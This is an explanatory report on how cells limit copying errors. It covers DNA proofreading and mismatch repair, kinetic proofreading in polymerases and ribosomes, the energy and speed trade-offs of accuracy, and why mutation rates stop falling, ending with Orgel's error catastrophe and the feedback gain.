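In *B. subtilis*, the exonuclease and mismatch repair do not reduce errors independently. Disabling the exonuclease raised the error rate about 34-fold in cells without mismatch repair, but roughly 170- to 260-fold in cells that had it. If the two checks were independent, the increase would have been the same in both. Mismatch repair normally removes 98% or 99% of the errors that reach it, but with the exonuclease disabled it removed only about 90%, probably because there were too many errors for the repair proteins to handle.

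The effect is stronger in *E. coli*. In *Extended sequence context shapes mutational bias in Escherichia coli*, Jago, Green and colleagues (2026) pooled 32 experiments and found that losing mismatch repair raised the mutation rate about 120-fold, while losing the exonuclease raised it about 4,000-fold. The exonuclease usually improves accuracy by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so its loss alone could not explain the second figure. Earlier work had shown that *E. coli* cells without a working exonuclease regain some of their accuracy if they make more of the repair proteins, which also suggests that mismatch repair is overloaded. Yeast may have more spare capacity, since mismatch repair in the surviving mutants still corrected more than 99% of the errors made by a polymerase with no exonuclease.

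An error rate per letter is also only an average. A polymerase tends to slip on runs of the same letter, which can leave a wrong letter next to the run. Jago and colleagues found that in *E. coli* without mismatch repair, a G that follows another G turned into a C about 50,000 times as often when seven Cs came after it as when none did. With both checks working, the difference largely disappeared.

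### Why a single test is not enough

Suppose that right and wrong units reach a copier equally often, but the copier holds the wrong ones less tightly. Let D be the difference in binding energy. Heat keeps shaking bound units loose, and the natural measure of its strength is kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A wrong unit then leaves sooner than a right one by a factor of

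f = exp(D/kT).

At equilibrium, when arrivals balance departures, wrong units occupy the site only 1/f as often as right ones. The error therefore cannot fall below

1/f = exp(−D/kT).

An error rate of one in 100 requires a difference of 4.6 kT between the binding energies of right and wrong units. *Thermodynamic cost, speed, fluctuations, and error reduction of biological copy machines* (Song and Hyeon, 2020) gives a difference of about 5 kT for DNA letters, which allows about seven errors in 1,000. Binding both kinds of unit more tightly doesn't help, because the error rate depends only on the difference. Waiting longer doesn't help either, because new wrong units keep arriving as the old ones leave.

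A copier that is not at equilibrium can make fewer errors than the equilibrium limit allows, even with one test, if the reaction runs faster for right units. Charles Bennett described this possibility in the 1970s. When the cell keeps up a large supply of letters and attaching them is practically irreversible, the error rate depends on the difference between the energy barriers that right and wrong letters must cross to join the strand. The polymerase's closing pocket works this way. Song and Hyeon modelled the polymerase of T7, a virus that infects bacteria, with its exonuclease disabled. In their model, the error rate fell below the equilibrium limit as the supply of letters rose. But this is still one test, and the enzyme's structure limits how well it can separate right letters from wrong ones.

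### How energy pays for another test

In the mid-1970s John Hopfield and Jacques Ninio each worked out a three-step scheme, called kinetic proofreading, by which a copier could use the same small difference twice.

1. A unit binds and may leave again. If the next step is slow enough for binding to settle into balance, there is one wrong unit in place for every f right ones.
2. The copier spends energy to move the bound unit into an activated state. This step is equally fast for right and wrong units, so the ratio is still one to f.
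3. The activated unit either joins the product or leaves. Let a be the rate at which right units leave, divided by the rate at which they join. Wrong units leave f times as fast, so for them the ratio is fa.

A right unit that reaches the activated state joins with probability 1/(1 + a), and a wrong one with probability 1/(1 + fa). The final ratio of wrong to right units is therefore

error = (1/f) × (1 + a)/(1 + fa).

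If activated units almost never leave, a is close to zero and the error rate stays near 1/f. As the fraction that leaves approaches one, a becomes very large and the error rate approaches 1/f², the square of the rate a single test achieves. With f = 100, the error rate falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000 at best. This accuracy takes extra energy, because the copier has already spent energy on each activated unit that leaves.

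| a | Error when f = 100 | Activated units discarded per finished unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 in 5,050 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1 in 9,100 | 10.1 |
| very large | approaches 1 in 10,000 | no upper limit |

The first tenfold improvement in accuracy wastes little, but the last few percent waste more than everything before them. Most discarded units are correct. At a = 0.1, the copier discards about 110 units for every 1,000 it finishes, and 100 of those are correct. Wrong units are already rare after binding, so a test that rejects only 9% of the correct units still rejects far more correct units than wrong ones.

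The scheme cannot work without energy, because units would enter the activated state through its exit, right and wrong ones equally often, skipping the binding test. At full equilibrium, the share of wrong units in any state depends only on the energy of that state, whatever route they took, and the error returns to 1/f. Using energy drives the process in one direction, so every unit has to pass both tests in order.

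When DNA polymerase attaches a nucleotide, it uses up the energy stored in the nucleotide's phosphates. The nucleotide could have left before this step, and the exonuclease can still remove it afterward. A removed nucleotide has only one phosphate left and can't be attached again until the cell adds two more.

GTP, a molecule that releases energy when it loses a phosphate, fuels many other reactions. Bacteria keep the ratio of GTP to its breakdown products at about a billion times its equilibrium value, according to *A recent intermezzo at the Ribosome Club*. This corresponds to about 20 kT per molecule, which sets an upper limit on accuracy no matter how many tests there are.

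### The same scheme in the ribosome

A ribosome builds a protein by reading messenger RNA three letters at a time. Each group of three, called a codon, specifies one amino acid. Small RNA molecules called tRNAs carry the amino acids, and each tRNA has three letters of its own that pair with the codon. To add the right amino acid, the ribosome must select the right tRNA, but some wrong tRNAs have only one mismatched pair with the codon. Noel and Whitford (2016), in *How EF-Tu can contribute to efficient proofreading of aa-tRNA by the ribosome*, point out that pairing energy alone can't explain how accurately ribosomes select tRNAs.

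A tRNA arrives at the ribosome attached to a protein called EF-Tu, which carries a GTP. The tRNA pairs with the codon and tends to fall off quickly if one base pair is wrong. If it stays, EF-Tu changes shape and irreversibly splits its GTP. *Insights into the base-pairing preferences of 8-oxoguanosine on the ribosome* explains that this happens much faster with the right tRNA, so the ribosome selects by reaction speed as well as by binding. EF-Tu then lets go. The right tRNA usually swings fully into place and adds its amino acid to the chain, while a wrong one usually falls out.

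Koslover, Lin and Phillips (2025), in *Many Will Enter, Few Will Win*, put numbers on a simplified version of this process. They estimate that about four near-matching wrong tRNAs compete with each right one. The right tRNA has an advantage of about 4 kT before the GTP is split and 8 kT after it. If binding were the only test, the ratio of wrong to right amino acids would be

4 × exp(−4) ≈ 0.07.

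At that rate fewer than one in a billion proteins of 300 amino acids would be free of errors. With both tests, the lowest possible ratio is

4 × exp(−12) ≈ 0.000025.

This minimum error rate is lower than squaring the effect of the binding test would give, because the later test is more selective. Koslover and colleagues estimate that real ribosomes make roughly one error per 4,000 amino acids, about ten times the minimum. At that rate, about 93% of proteins 300 amino acids long would have no errors.

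*Human protein synthesis requires aminoacyl-tRNA pivoting during proofreading* gives measured error rates of one in 1,000 to 10,000 codons for bacteria and one in 10,000 to 100,000 for eukaryotes. The rate also depends on which bases are mismatched, and *Geometric alignment of aminoacyl-tRNA relative to catalytic centers of the ribosome* gives an overall range of one in 100 to one in a million. Proofreading evens out some of these differences. In *Proofreading neutralizes potential error hotspots in genetic code translation by transfer RNAs*, experiments with purified *E. coli* components tested three tRNAs against every codon that nearly matched them, and proofreading compensated for mismatches that the initial selection let through too often.

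Even the best of these ribosomes are much less accurate than DNA copying. Cells can tolerate this because a faulty protein is usually one of many copies and eventually breaks down, whereas an error in DNA passes to every descendant. The exception is a faulty protein in the copying machinery, which can cause further errors.

A ribosome tests only the tRNA, not the amino acid attached to it. If an enzyme has loaded a tRNA with the wrong amino acid, the ribosome will add it to the protein. The loading enzymes therefore need their own checks, especially for amino acids as similar as isoleucine and valine, which differ by one carbon atom and two hydrogens.

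### What accuracy costs

Most of the letters wasted in DNA copying are correct ones that the exonuclease cuts out by mistake. Yu, Kolomeisky and Igoshin (2021), in *The energy cost and optimal design of networks for biological discrimination*, put the rate for the T7 polymerase at about eight for every 10,000 letters added. A bacterium with five million letter pairs adds ten million letters each time it copies its genome. With a polymerase like T7's, it would discard about 8,000 correct letters and at most 1,000 wrong ones, which together are less than 0.1% of the letters added.

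Mismatch repair uses more material per error, because it replaces a whole stretch of DNA to correct one letter, but it corrects far fewer errors. Enrico Bena and colleagues' figures imply about 0.14 repairs per generation in *E. coli*. Even if each repair replaced 1,000 letters, this would average 140 letters per generation, out of more than nine million. The cell also has to make the repair proteins and keep them ready.

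Koslover and colleagues estimate that a ribosome wastes about 0.1 GTP per amino acid on tRNAs that detach after their GTP is split. The waste is low because initial selection is fairly good, so more than 90% of the tRNAs that reach GTP splitting are correct. A rejected tRNA also keeps its amino acid and can be reused with a new GTP.

Biochemists usually measure the energy needed to make a protein in high-energy phosphate bonds. Loading the tRNA uses two, EF-Tu uses one as GTP, and moving the ribosome to the next codon uses another GTP, for a total of four per amino acid. The 0.1 GTP wasted on discarded tRNAs adds about 2.5%. By common estimates, protein synthesis uses half to two-thirds of a fast-growing bacterium's energy, so discarded tRNAs would account for a little over 1% of the cell's total. DNA synthesis uses only a few percent, so replacing the correct nucleotides that the exonuclease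 removes would take less than a ten-thousandth of the total.

The estimate of the energy spent on protein accuracy is much larger if it includes the GTP that EF-Tu splits in every successful attempt, which the second test requires. Counted this way, accuracy takes about a quarter of the energy used directly to make a protein, or around 15% of the cell's energy. Koslover and colleagues argue that the same GTP also helps to drive the formation of the protein chain, in which case only part of its energy is spent on accuracy. A fair estimate is probably between 1% and 15% of the cell's energy, and it depends more on how one divides the GTP's energy between these two roles than on any measurement.

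### How close enzymes come to the minimum

Yu and colleagues asked how little energy an enzyme could spend on proofreading for a given error. For the Hopfield scheme, the smallest number of activated units discarded per finished unit is

(1 − η²f²) / ((1 + η)(ηf² − 1)),

where η is the error, the ratio of wrong to right products. This is zero when η is 1/f, and it rises without limit as η approaches 1/f². The rows of the table for f = 100 lie exactly on this curve, because the derivation assumed ideal conditions, with binding in balance and the later steps irreversible. Any departure from those conditions costs more. To check the result, Yu and colleagues generated 20,000 versions of the scheme with random reaction rates but the same f. None of them beat the bound.

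Yu and colleagues also extended the formula to schemes with several proofreading steps. With n steps, the lowest possible error is 1/f^(n+1). For a given error, more steps mean less waste, but the savings soon shrink. For an error of one in 1,000 with f = 100, the minimum waste is 0.11 units with one step, 0.055 with two, and at best about 0.033, however many steps are added. Doubling f to 200 lowers the minimum to 0.025 with just one step. They suggest that this may be why enzymes with many proofreading steps are rare.

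Real enzymes can also favour the right unit at other steps, such as the one that forms the product. Yu and colleagues derived a version of the bound for these cases and applied it to three enzymes whose reaction rates other researchers had measured.

The T7 polymerase uses only 4.3% more energy on proofreading than the minimum for its error rate of about one in 100 million. Another comparison in the same paper suggests a larger gap, though still less than a factor of two: the enzyme cuts out about 8 correct letters for every 10,000 it adds, and the lowest possible number is 4.5. The enzyme could in principle reach one error in 10 billion, but it would then discard about one letter for every letter it kept, which would roughly double the energy needed to copy DNA.

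The *E. coli* ribosome is far from the bound. The supplement to *The energy cost and optimal design of networks for biological discrimination* gives its error as about one in 1,200. In theory, the ribosome could reach about one in 700,000 without proofreading, so the minimum proofreading cost at its actual error rate is zero. The much higher 7% error that Koslover and colleagues calculated for a single test comes from a simplified model in which right and wrong tRNAs differ only in how fast they leave. Yu and colleagues also counted differences in the speed of the forward steps.

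To use those differences fully, the ribosome would have to make its last step much slower than the earlier ones. Yu and colleagues calculate that, without proofreading, this step would need to be about 700 times slower just to keep the present error rate. Proofreading therefore saves time, and at the ribosome's actual speed it improves accuracy about 20-fold. Although the ribosome is far from the bound, it wastes little energy if Koslover and colleagues are right that it uses about 0.1 GTP per amino acid, where the theoretical minimum is zero.

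The third enzyme loads isoleucine onto its tRNA and has to reject valine. It uses 2.6 times the minimum energy for proofreading, but proofreading is a small part of its total energy use, which is less than 20% above the optimum. Here too, Yu and colleagues think a need for speed explains the gap.

How well an enzyme performs also depends on the measure. Song and Hyeon assessed enzymes by how steadily they make their product for the energy they use. They found that both the T7 polymerase and the *E. coli* ribosome are close to the physical limit on this measure.

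It is less clear that energy explains why cells do not copy their DNA even more accurately. Yu and colleagues suggest that it might, because the energy required rises steeply near the minimum error. Tanneur and colleagues describe a different hypothesis, the drift barrier, in which selection lowers the mutation rate until any further improvement would bring so little advantage that chance outweighs it. Energy need not be involved. They also mention bacteria that evolved under artificial conditions to have mutation rates ten times lower than those in nature, so the natural rate is not a physical limit. The small amount of energy required supports this view, at least for bacteria. If their polymerases behave like T7's, a tenfold lower error rate would mean discarding about 1% of the letters, which would increase the cell's energy use by less than a thousandth.

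## When accuracy costs speed, and when it does not

A copier that checks every unit should finish later than one that does not. The checks take time, and most of the units they reject are correct, so the copier has to add them again. In a growing population, this delay can matter more than the wasted energy, because whichever type doubles faster soon outnumbers the rest.

### Ribosomes that trade speed for accuracy

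In the 1960s, researchers isolated mutants of *E. coli* whose ribosomes make fewer errors than normal. These mutants grow slowly, which *D-stem mutation in an essential tRNA increases translation speed* attributes to slower protein synthesis. The same study found a mutant tRNA that makes translation faster but less accurate.

However, bacteria with error-prone ribosomes also grow more slowly than normal bacteria. *Rate and accuracy of bacterial protein synthesis revisited* (Johansson, Lovmar and Ehrenberg, 2008) explains both results with a simple model, in which growth is proportional to the number of working ribosomes multiplied by their speed and by the quality of the proteins they make. Greater accuracy improves the proteins but eventually slows the ribosomes, so growth is fastest at an intermediate level of accuracy.

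How much speed does accuracy cost? Suppose a ribosome has a single test, which can favour the right tRNA over a wrong one by a factor of at most d. With a as in Hopfield's scheme (the rate at which right tRNAs leave, divided by the rate at which they go on to the next step), the accuracy A, the factor by which the test actually favours the right tRNA, is

A = (1 + da)/(1 + a).

The ribosome is fastest when no right tRNA leaves, so its speed relative to that maximum is the share of right tRNAs that pass, 1/(1 + a), which works out as

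relative speed = (d − A)/(d − 1).

With two equal tests, √A takes the place of A, and the whole expression is squared. For d = 1,000 in each test, the formulas give these speeds:

| Accuracy A | Speed with one test | Speed with two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | over 99% |
| 100 | 90% | 98% |
| 500 | 50% | 96% |
| 900 | 10% | 94% |
| 10,000 | impossible | 81% |
| 250,000 | impossible | 25% |

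A single test can reach a tenth of its maximum accuracy almost for free, and nearly all of the cost comes after that. The second column of speeds is a surprise if one expects every extra check to cause delay. At a given accuracy, two tests lose fewer right tRNAs than one, because neither has to work near its limit. (The formula leaves out the time that the second test itself takes.)

Johansson, Zhang and Ehrenberg, in *Genetic code translation displays a linear trade-off between efficiency and accuracy*, tested the linear relationship using purified *E. coli* components and a tRNA that carries the amino acid lysine and reads the codon AAA. They measured how efficiently the tRNA triggered the splitting of GTP at AAA and at the eight wrong codons that differ from it by one letter. Adding 10 millimoles of magnesium per litre tripled the efficiency of correct reading but raised the misreading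 of one codon, GAA, almost 100-fold. The accuracy of this first test against GAA therefore fell from about 3,000 to about 100. For each wrong codon, efficiency plotted against accuracy gave a straight line. The accuracy at which the line reached zero efficiency was the maximum possible, and it ranged from about 1,500 to about 25,000 depending on the mismatch.

Proofreading after GTP is split increases accuracy further. At the magnesium level where correct reading loses 10% of its efficiency, the first test favoured AAA over GAA by a factor of 500 and proofreading by another factor of 10, for a combined factor of 5,000. With no added magnesium, the factors were 3,000 and 50, for a combined factor of 150,000, but efficiency was only a third of its maximum.

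Living cells tell these two codons apart by a factor of more than 1,300, from which Johansson, Zhang and Ehrenberg inferred that cells give up at least 2% of the efficiency. This estimate comes from a single pair of codons, and other pairs may differ. *Proofreading neutralizes potential error hotspots in genetic code translation by transfer RNAs* later reported that total accuracy varied by five orders of magnitude across tRNAs and mismatches when magnesium was adjusted so that accuracy in the test tube matched that in living *E. coli*. Accepting a tRNA takes only part of the time spent on each amino acid, so protein synthesis as a whole slows by a smaller percentage than the efficiency falls.

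The growth model predicts more accuracy than most measurements find. The 2008 review put the best error rate at roughly one per 100,000 amino acids, while Koslover and colleagues estimated one per 4,000 for real ribosomes. The prediction depends on how much harm a faulty protein does, which the review estimated only roughly.

The model also ignores the time that wrong tRNAs spend occupying the ribosome. In one example from the review, 2% of the tRNAs match the codon, 15% nearly match and 83% do not match at all. If all tRNAs left sooner, the ribosome would lose a few more right ones but would spend less time blocked, so up to a point speed and accuracy would rise together. Using rate constants measured by another group, Johansson and colleagues calculated that blocking would cut protein synthesis from about seven amino acids a second to about one. This is so slow that they doubted whether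 those constants apply in living cells.

DNA polymerases can show the same trade-off. Some mutants of T4, another virus that infects bacteria, have polymerases that make fewer errors than normal but also cut out more of the correct letters they have just added. Polymerases can also remove many correct letters for reasons other than strict checking. Singh, Pandey and colleagues (2020), in *Excessive excision of correct nucleotides during DNA synthesis explained by replication hurdles*, studied T7 polymerase together with the other proteins that copy the virus's DNA. It removed nearly 7% of correct letters, almost 90 times the rate that Yu and colleagues used for the enzyme. Singh and colleagues found similar behaviour in two other polymerases. They attribute the removal to obstacles to copying and rule out routine proofreading as the cause.

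### The best that any enzyme could do

The possible versions of an enzyme can be compared by speed, error rate and energy use. Some versions are worse than another on all three. The rest form the Pareto front, the only place where improving one property must worsen at least one other. In the single-test example with d = 1,000, an enzyme at 60% of maximum speed with an accuracy of 100 is behind the front, because it could have an accuracy of 400 at the same speed, or 90% of maximum speed at the same accuracy.

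Whether faster copying is less accurate depends on which rate constant changes. If bound units go on to the next step faster, copying speeds up but becomes less accurate. If correct and incorrect units both arrive faster, copying speeds up at the same accuracy. A better-shaped binding pocket, which raises d, improves accuracy without slowing copying.

In 2017 Kinshuk Banerjee, Anatoly Kolomeisky and Oleg Igoshin examined how changing individual rate constants would affect the speed and accuracy of two enzymes, T7 polymerase and the *E. coli* ribosome. They started from measured values and used first-passage analysis, which gives the average time until an enzyme first completes a product and the chance that the product is wrong. Some changes traded speed against accuracy, but others would have improved both. In *Understanding Molecular Mechanisms of Biological Error Correction*, Kolomeisky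 presents this work as a challenge to the view that greater accuracy always reduces speed. Where there was a trade-off, the enzymes were close to their maximum speed but well below their maximum accuracy. Song and Hyeon likewise describe the ribosome's time per amino acid as close to its minimum and its error as far above its own minimum.

A follow-up by Mallory, Kolomeisky and Igoshin, *Trade-Offs between Error, Speed, Noise and Energy Dissipation in Biological Processes*, added energy use and the randomness of the timing, and ranked speed as the most important property for both enzymes and energy as the second. Selection therefore seems to have favoured speed once errors were rare enough to tolerate. This inference from the present rate constants is limited because the calculation can change one constant alone, while a mutation in a protein may alter several at once. Some of the improvements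 may therefore be chemically impossible.

T7 polymerase is better tuned than the ribosome. *An energy-speed-accuracy relation in complex networks for biological discrimination* (2017) compared it with normal, error-prone and hyperaccurate ribosomes. By the paper's measures, the polymerase worked about 100 times faster than the ribosomes and dissipated energy at about a hundredth of their rate, yet its error was about 1,000 times lower. The three kinds of ribosome differed much less. It makes sense for selection to act more strongly on DNA copying, because descendants inherit its errors.

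Theorists disagree about how close enzymes are to the front. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* agrees that speed, accuracy and energy conflict only at the limit of what a system's reaction rates allow, but finds that real proofreading systems have evolved close to that limit. The answer depends partly on which changes a model permits. An enzyme that distinguishes right units from wrong ones only by how fast they leave has a worse front than one whose energy-using step also runs faster for the right unit. *Individual and combined benefits of different nonequilibrium proofreading mechanisms* (2023) found that combining the two mechanisms gives the fastest and most accurate selection, and that DNA copying and protein synthesis both combine them.

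### When a wrong unit stalls the copier

So far an error has cost the copier no time. In DNA copying it does, because the polymerase adds the next letter much more slowly after a mismatch. The wrong letter leaves the end of the strand out of line, so the next one does not fit properly. Ravasio, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order*, collected measurements in which one error slowed the next addition by a factor of anywhere from ten to a million. The average time to copy L letters is then

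time ≈ L × t + L × u × τ,

where t is the time per letter without stalls, u is the error rate and τ is the delay each error causes. Stricter checking increases t but reduces u, so it saves time overall if the stalls it prevents last longer than the checks.

In this example of Hopfield's scheme, f is 100, so the error rate without proofreading is one in 100. Each activated letter takes one unit of time, whether the enzyme keeps or discards it. The table gives the error rate at which copying is fastest.

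| Length of a stall | Error rate at the fastest setting | Time per letter without proofreading | Time per letter at the fastest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 310 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,400 | 11 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,100 | about 10,000 | 121 |

With stalls of 1,000 units, an enzyme selected only for speed would end up 24 times as accurate as one without proofreading, and more than six times as fast. Beyond that point, further accuracy slows copying, as it usually does.

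Ravasio and colleagues simulated this kind of evolution without building in proofreading. Their model enzyme was a network of seven states with random reaction rates, and at the start it used no energy to drive the reactions in one direction. They mutated the rates and selected only for the speed of copying a long strand. In ten runs, copying became faster and errors became rarer. The enzymes also used more energy and, not counting stalls, spent longer on each letter, so they had evolved proofreading that saved more time than it took. In a separate comparison at the same error rate of 2%, copying was faster with proofreading and a strong energy supply than with a scheme that removes errors by letting the assembly step run backwards.

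According to UChicago News' *UChicago scientists clock a driving factor in the evolution of error correction*, the idea arose when the group was studying mutant DNA polymerases and noticed that those that made more mistakes were also slower. The group's paper on this appeared in *Science* in February 2026.

The main experimental support for the idea that accuracy and speed can increase together comes from 171 variants of a polymerase that copies a small piece of DNA in yeast, which another team had made and measured for a different purpose. Their error rates span four orders of magnitude, and the more accurate variants tended to be more active. *Higher accuracy due to higher speeds in copying information* describes the same pattern in proofreading polymerases more generally, where mutations that raise the error rate usually make the polymerase slower or more likely to fall off the strand.

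Speed was measured only indirectly, by the number of DNA copies per cell, which also depends on how long the polymerase stays attached. A more basic problem is that most random mutations damage an enzyme, and a damaged enzyme may be both slow and inaccurate for reasons unrelated to stalling. Ravasio and colleagues partly address this by looking at the best variants, which trace out the front. They add that in experiments with only a few mutants, two enzymes behind the front can appear to trade speed for accuracy even when the front itself shows no such trade-off. Ravasio, Husain and colleagues have since begun to measure speed and error rate together in new polymerase variants, in *Experimental evolution of kinetic proofreading*.

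Stalling helps proofreading. *Substrate specificity and proposed structure of the proofreading complex* simulated what happens to a mismatch at the end of a strand, using reaction rates measured for T7 polymerase. The exonuclease removed about 99.5% of such mismatches before the polymerase could add another letter. When the polymerase did add one, it nearly always stalled again, which gave the exonuclease more chances to remove the mismatch.

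It is less clear whether stalls slow copying enough to explain the exonuclease. Polymerases attach a wrong letter about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 additions, so each stall would have to last as long as 10,000 to 100,000 normal additions to double the copying time. Some measured stalls are that long, but many are not. The explanation is much stronger for early copiers. If they made one error per 100 letters, stalls as long as 100 normal additions would double the copying time, so proofreading could have spread before there was any long message to protect.

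### When it pays to start again

A copier can benefit from stalls even if it cannot recognise an error. Suppose that an attempt takes one unit of time if it goes well and S units if it goes wrong, which happens with probability u. The average time is (1 − u) + uS. Now let the copier abandon any attempt that has not finished after one unit. It needs 1/(1 − u) attempts on average, each lasting one unit, so the deadline saves time if

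S > 1 + 1/(1 − u).

When errors are rare, a faulty attempt has to take only slightly more than twice as long as a good one, but when 90% of attempts go wrong, it has to take more than eleven times as long, because the next attempt will probably fail too.

*When proofreading improves both speed and accuracy* (Biswas and Mahadevan, 2026) also removed the deadline. In its model, the copier cuts off the last unit at random moments, whether that unit is right or wrong. Let T be the time between attaching one unit and being ready for the next, T₀ the time needed to fetch a replacement, and angle brackets an average over right and wrong units together. We can find the condition by considering a single cut.

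A random moment is more likely to fall in a long wait than in a short one, just as a passenger who turns up at random is more likely to reach the bus stop during a long gap between buses. The average wait still remaining at that moment is ⟨T²⟩/(2⟨T⟩). The cut saves this time, but the copier must then fetch a replacement and begin a new wait. Occasional cutting therefore speeds up copying if

⟨T²⟩/(2⟨T⟩) > ⟨T₀⟩ + ⟨T⟩.

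The condition for better accuracy is simpler. Wrong units must wait longer on average than right ones, so that cuts hit them more often.

If the normal wait is 1, a stall is exactly 1,000 and the replacement time is 1, random cutting improves both speed and accuracy at any error rate between about one in 330,000 and just under one in two. Below that range, the cuts fall mostly on correct units, and there are too few stalls for cutting to save time. Above it, the replacement is too likely to be wrong.

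The upper limit disappears if stalls vary enough in length. For very long stalls, the condition reduces to

CV > √(2u − 1),

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the stall time divided by its mean. It always holds when fewer than half of the units are wrong. At an error rate of 60%, the standard deviation must be more than 45% of the mean. Shorter stalls need more variation, and with stalls averaging only three times the normal wait, Biswas and Mahadevan put the figure at 87%. Variation helps because a stall that is still going when the cut comes is probably one of the long ones. Earlier work had considered only the average length. Stalls that end at a constant random rate have a CV of 1, and some experiments have found even more variation, so real stalls often satisfy the condition. It is sufficient but not necessary, because frequent cutting sometimes saves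 time even when occasional cutting does not.

Biswas and Mahadevan also give a case in which checking always causes delay. A T cell, a type of immune cell, responds to a foreign molecule only if the molecule stays attached while the cell completes a series of chemical steps. In their model, the steps all take the same average time, so the total time varies too little for a restart to save time. Faster detachment can make the response more accurate but always makes it slower.

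Starting again also wastes more work as the task gets longer. *Conditioning as a route to stereotyped behavior in growing populations* modelled cells that must complete several actions before dividing and that restart if they miss a deadline. With a few actions, tighter deadlines made the cells more orderly and faster-growing. With more actions, tighter deadlines still made the cells more orderly but slowed their growth, because each restart discarded more finished work. Adding save points, which preserve correctly completed stages, restored the growth advantage. Cells do something similar when they build a virus's head and tail separately and then join them. A polymerase loses almost no work when it corrects an error, because it removes only a single letter.

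### Why mutation rates stop where they do

Selection for speed alone cannot account for the very low error rates of modern cells. In *B. subtilis*, about one letter in 60 million is wrong after exonuclease proofreading. Even if each of those errors delayed the polymerase by the time it takes to add 10,000 letters, copying would take less than 0.02% longer. Mismatch repair works behind the polymerase, so it cannot prevent stalls. Ravasio and colleagues suggest that selection for speed might explain why some mutation rates are lower than mutational load alone can account for, but at error rates this low it could do so only if stalls were extremely long.

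Error rates may settle where they do because the energy needed for further accuracy outweighs the benefit. By the earlier estimate, a tenfold lower error rate would take less than 0.1% of a bacterium's energy, and perhaps only about 0.03%. The benefit is also small. A bacterium has about 0.003 mutations per genome copy, so removing nine-tenths of them would raise its growth by at most 0.27% per round of copying, and by only about 0.03% if one mutation in ten is harmful. Even a small energy demand could therefore be enough to stop selection from lowering the error rate further.

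The alternative is the biologist Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis. Chance partly determines which individuals leave descendants, so selection cannot reliably favour an advantage much smaller than 1/N, where N is the effective population size. This is the size of an idealised population in which chance would have the same influence, and it is usually far below the actual headcount. Each improvement in accuracy leaves fewer mutations for the next one to prevent, so the advantage of further improvements eventually falls below 1/N. Mutations in the genes for copying and repair usually impair those processes, which pushes the error rate back up.

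The main evidence is that species with larger effective populations tend to have lower mutation rates, whereas a physical limit on copying would not depend on population size. Humans, with an effective population of around 10,000, have roughly one mutation per 100 million DNA letters per generation, while many bacteria have fewer than one per billion. Human cells copy DNA at least as accurately as bacteria do at each division, but the human rate per generation is higher because many divisions separate a fertilised egg from the eggs or sperm it eventually produces. Comparing bacteria with each other avoids this problem. *Mesoplasma florum*, which has a small genome and a relatively small effective population, has about one mutation per 100 million letters per generation, roughly 30 times the rate in *B. subtilis*.

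The hypothesis is harder to apply to the largest bacterial populations. Suppose a bacterium has 0.0003 harmful mutations per genome copy, and a new variant of its polymerase prevents a tenth of them. If the bacteria never exchange genes, the variant's long-term advantage is 0.00003. With an effective population (N) of 100 million, this is 3,000 times larger than 1/N, so chance alone should not stop selection from favouring the variant. Gene exchange would weaken the advantage by separating the variant from the genomes it has protected. The improvements available to a real polymerase may also be much smaller than a tenth.

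Drift is therefore a good explanation for why accuracy stops improving in species with small populations, but in abundant bacteria, selection could stop before drift matters if greater accuracy slightly reduces fitness. Laboratory bacteria with mutation rates ten times below natural ones show that greater accuracy is possible, but it may still reduce fitness. Growing such a strain in competition with its ancestor could reveal a 1% disadvantage, but a 0.03% disadvantage would be very hard to detect.

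## When the copying machinery builds its own successor

So far we have treated a copier's accuracy as fixed by its design. But ribosomes are partly protein, and they make all of a cell's protein, including the protein in new ribosomes. In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel pointed out that a faulty ribosome might therefore build a faultier one, even if the cell's DNA was intact.

The enzymes that load amino acids onto tRNAs also help make their own replacements. Suppose one copy of the isoleucine enzyme has a wrong amino acid near its binding pocket and rejects valine less reliably. Valine then turns up in place of isoleucine in proteins all over the cell. Some of those proteins are new loading enzymes, and a few of these will be less accurate than the enzymes they replace. Orgel argued that such errors would build up until protein synthesis failed, and that this might be a cause of ageing. Biologists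 call this the error catastrophe. They use the same name for what happens beyond Eigen's error threshold, where the errors are in the copied message, which stays correct in Orgel's case.

### The feedback gain

Orgel published a correction in 1970. An inaccurate ribosome does pass on some of its inaccuracy, but the errors run away only if it passes on enough. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked*, give his revised rule, which in this report's symbols is

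next error = a + g × present error.

Here a is the fresh error, the rate at which even a flawless ribosome goes wrong, and g is the feedback gain, the fraction of a copier's own error that reappears in the copier it builds. If the first generation has only the fresh error, the second has a + ga, the third a + ga + g²a, and so on. When g is below 1, each new term is smaller than the last and the error settles at

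a/(1 − g).

When g is 1, every generation adds another a, and when g is above 1, each addition is larger than the last. The table shows errors per 10,000 amino acids when the fresh error is 1 per 10,000.

| Generation | g = 0.5 | g = 0.9 | g = 1 | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.7 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 4.7 | 6 | 21 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 11 | 171 |
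| 20 | 2.0 | 8.9 | 21 | 9,974 |
| Final level | 2 | 10 | none | none |

By generation 20 in the last column, almost every amino acid would be wrong, and a real cell would have died long before. The columns for 0.9 and 1 are hard to tell apart for the first few generations. When g is below 1, the error rate's distance from its final level is multiplied by g each generation, so closing nine-tenths of that distance takes about three generations at g = 0.5, 22 at 0.9 and 229 at 0.99. A rising error rate is therefore not enough to show that a catastrophe is under way.

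In a growing cell, old ribosomes keep working alongside new ones, and only about half are new after each doubling. This slows any change in the error rate, but its final level is still a/(1 − g) and the critical gain is still 1.

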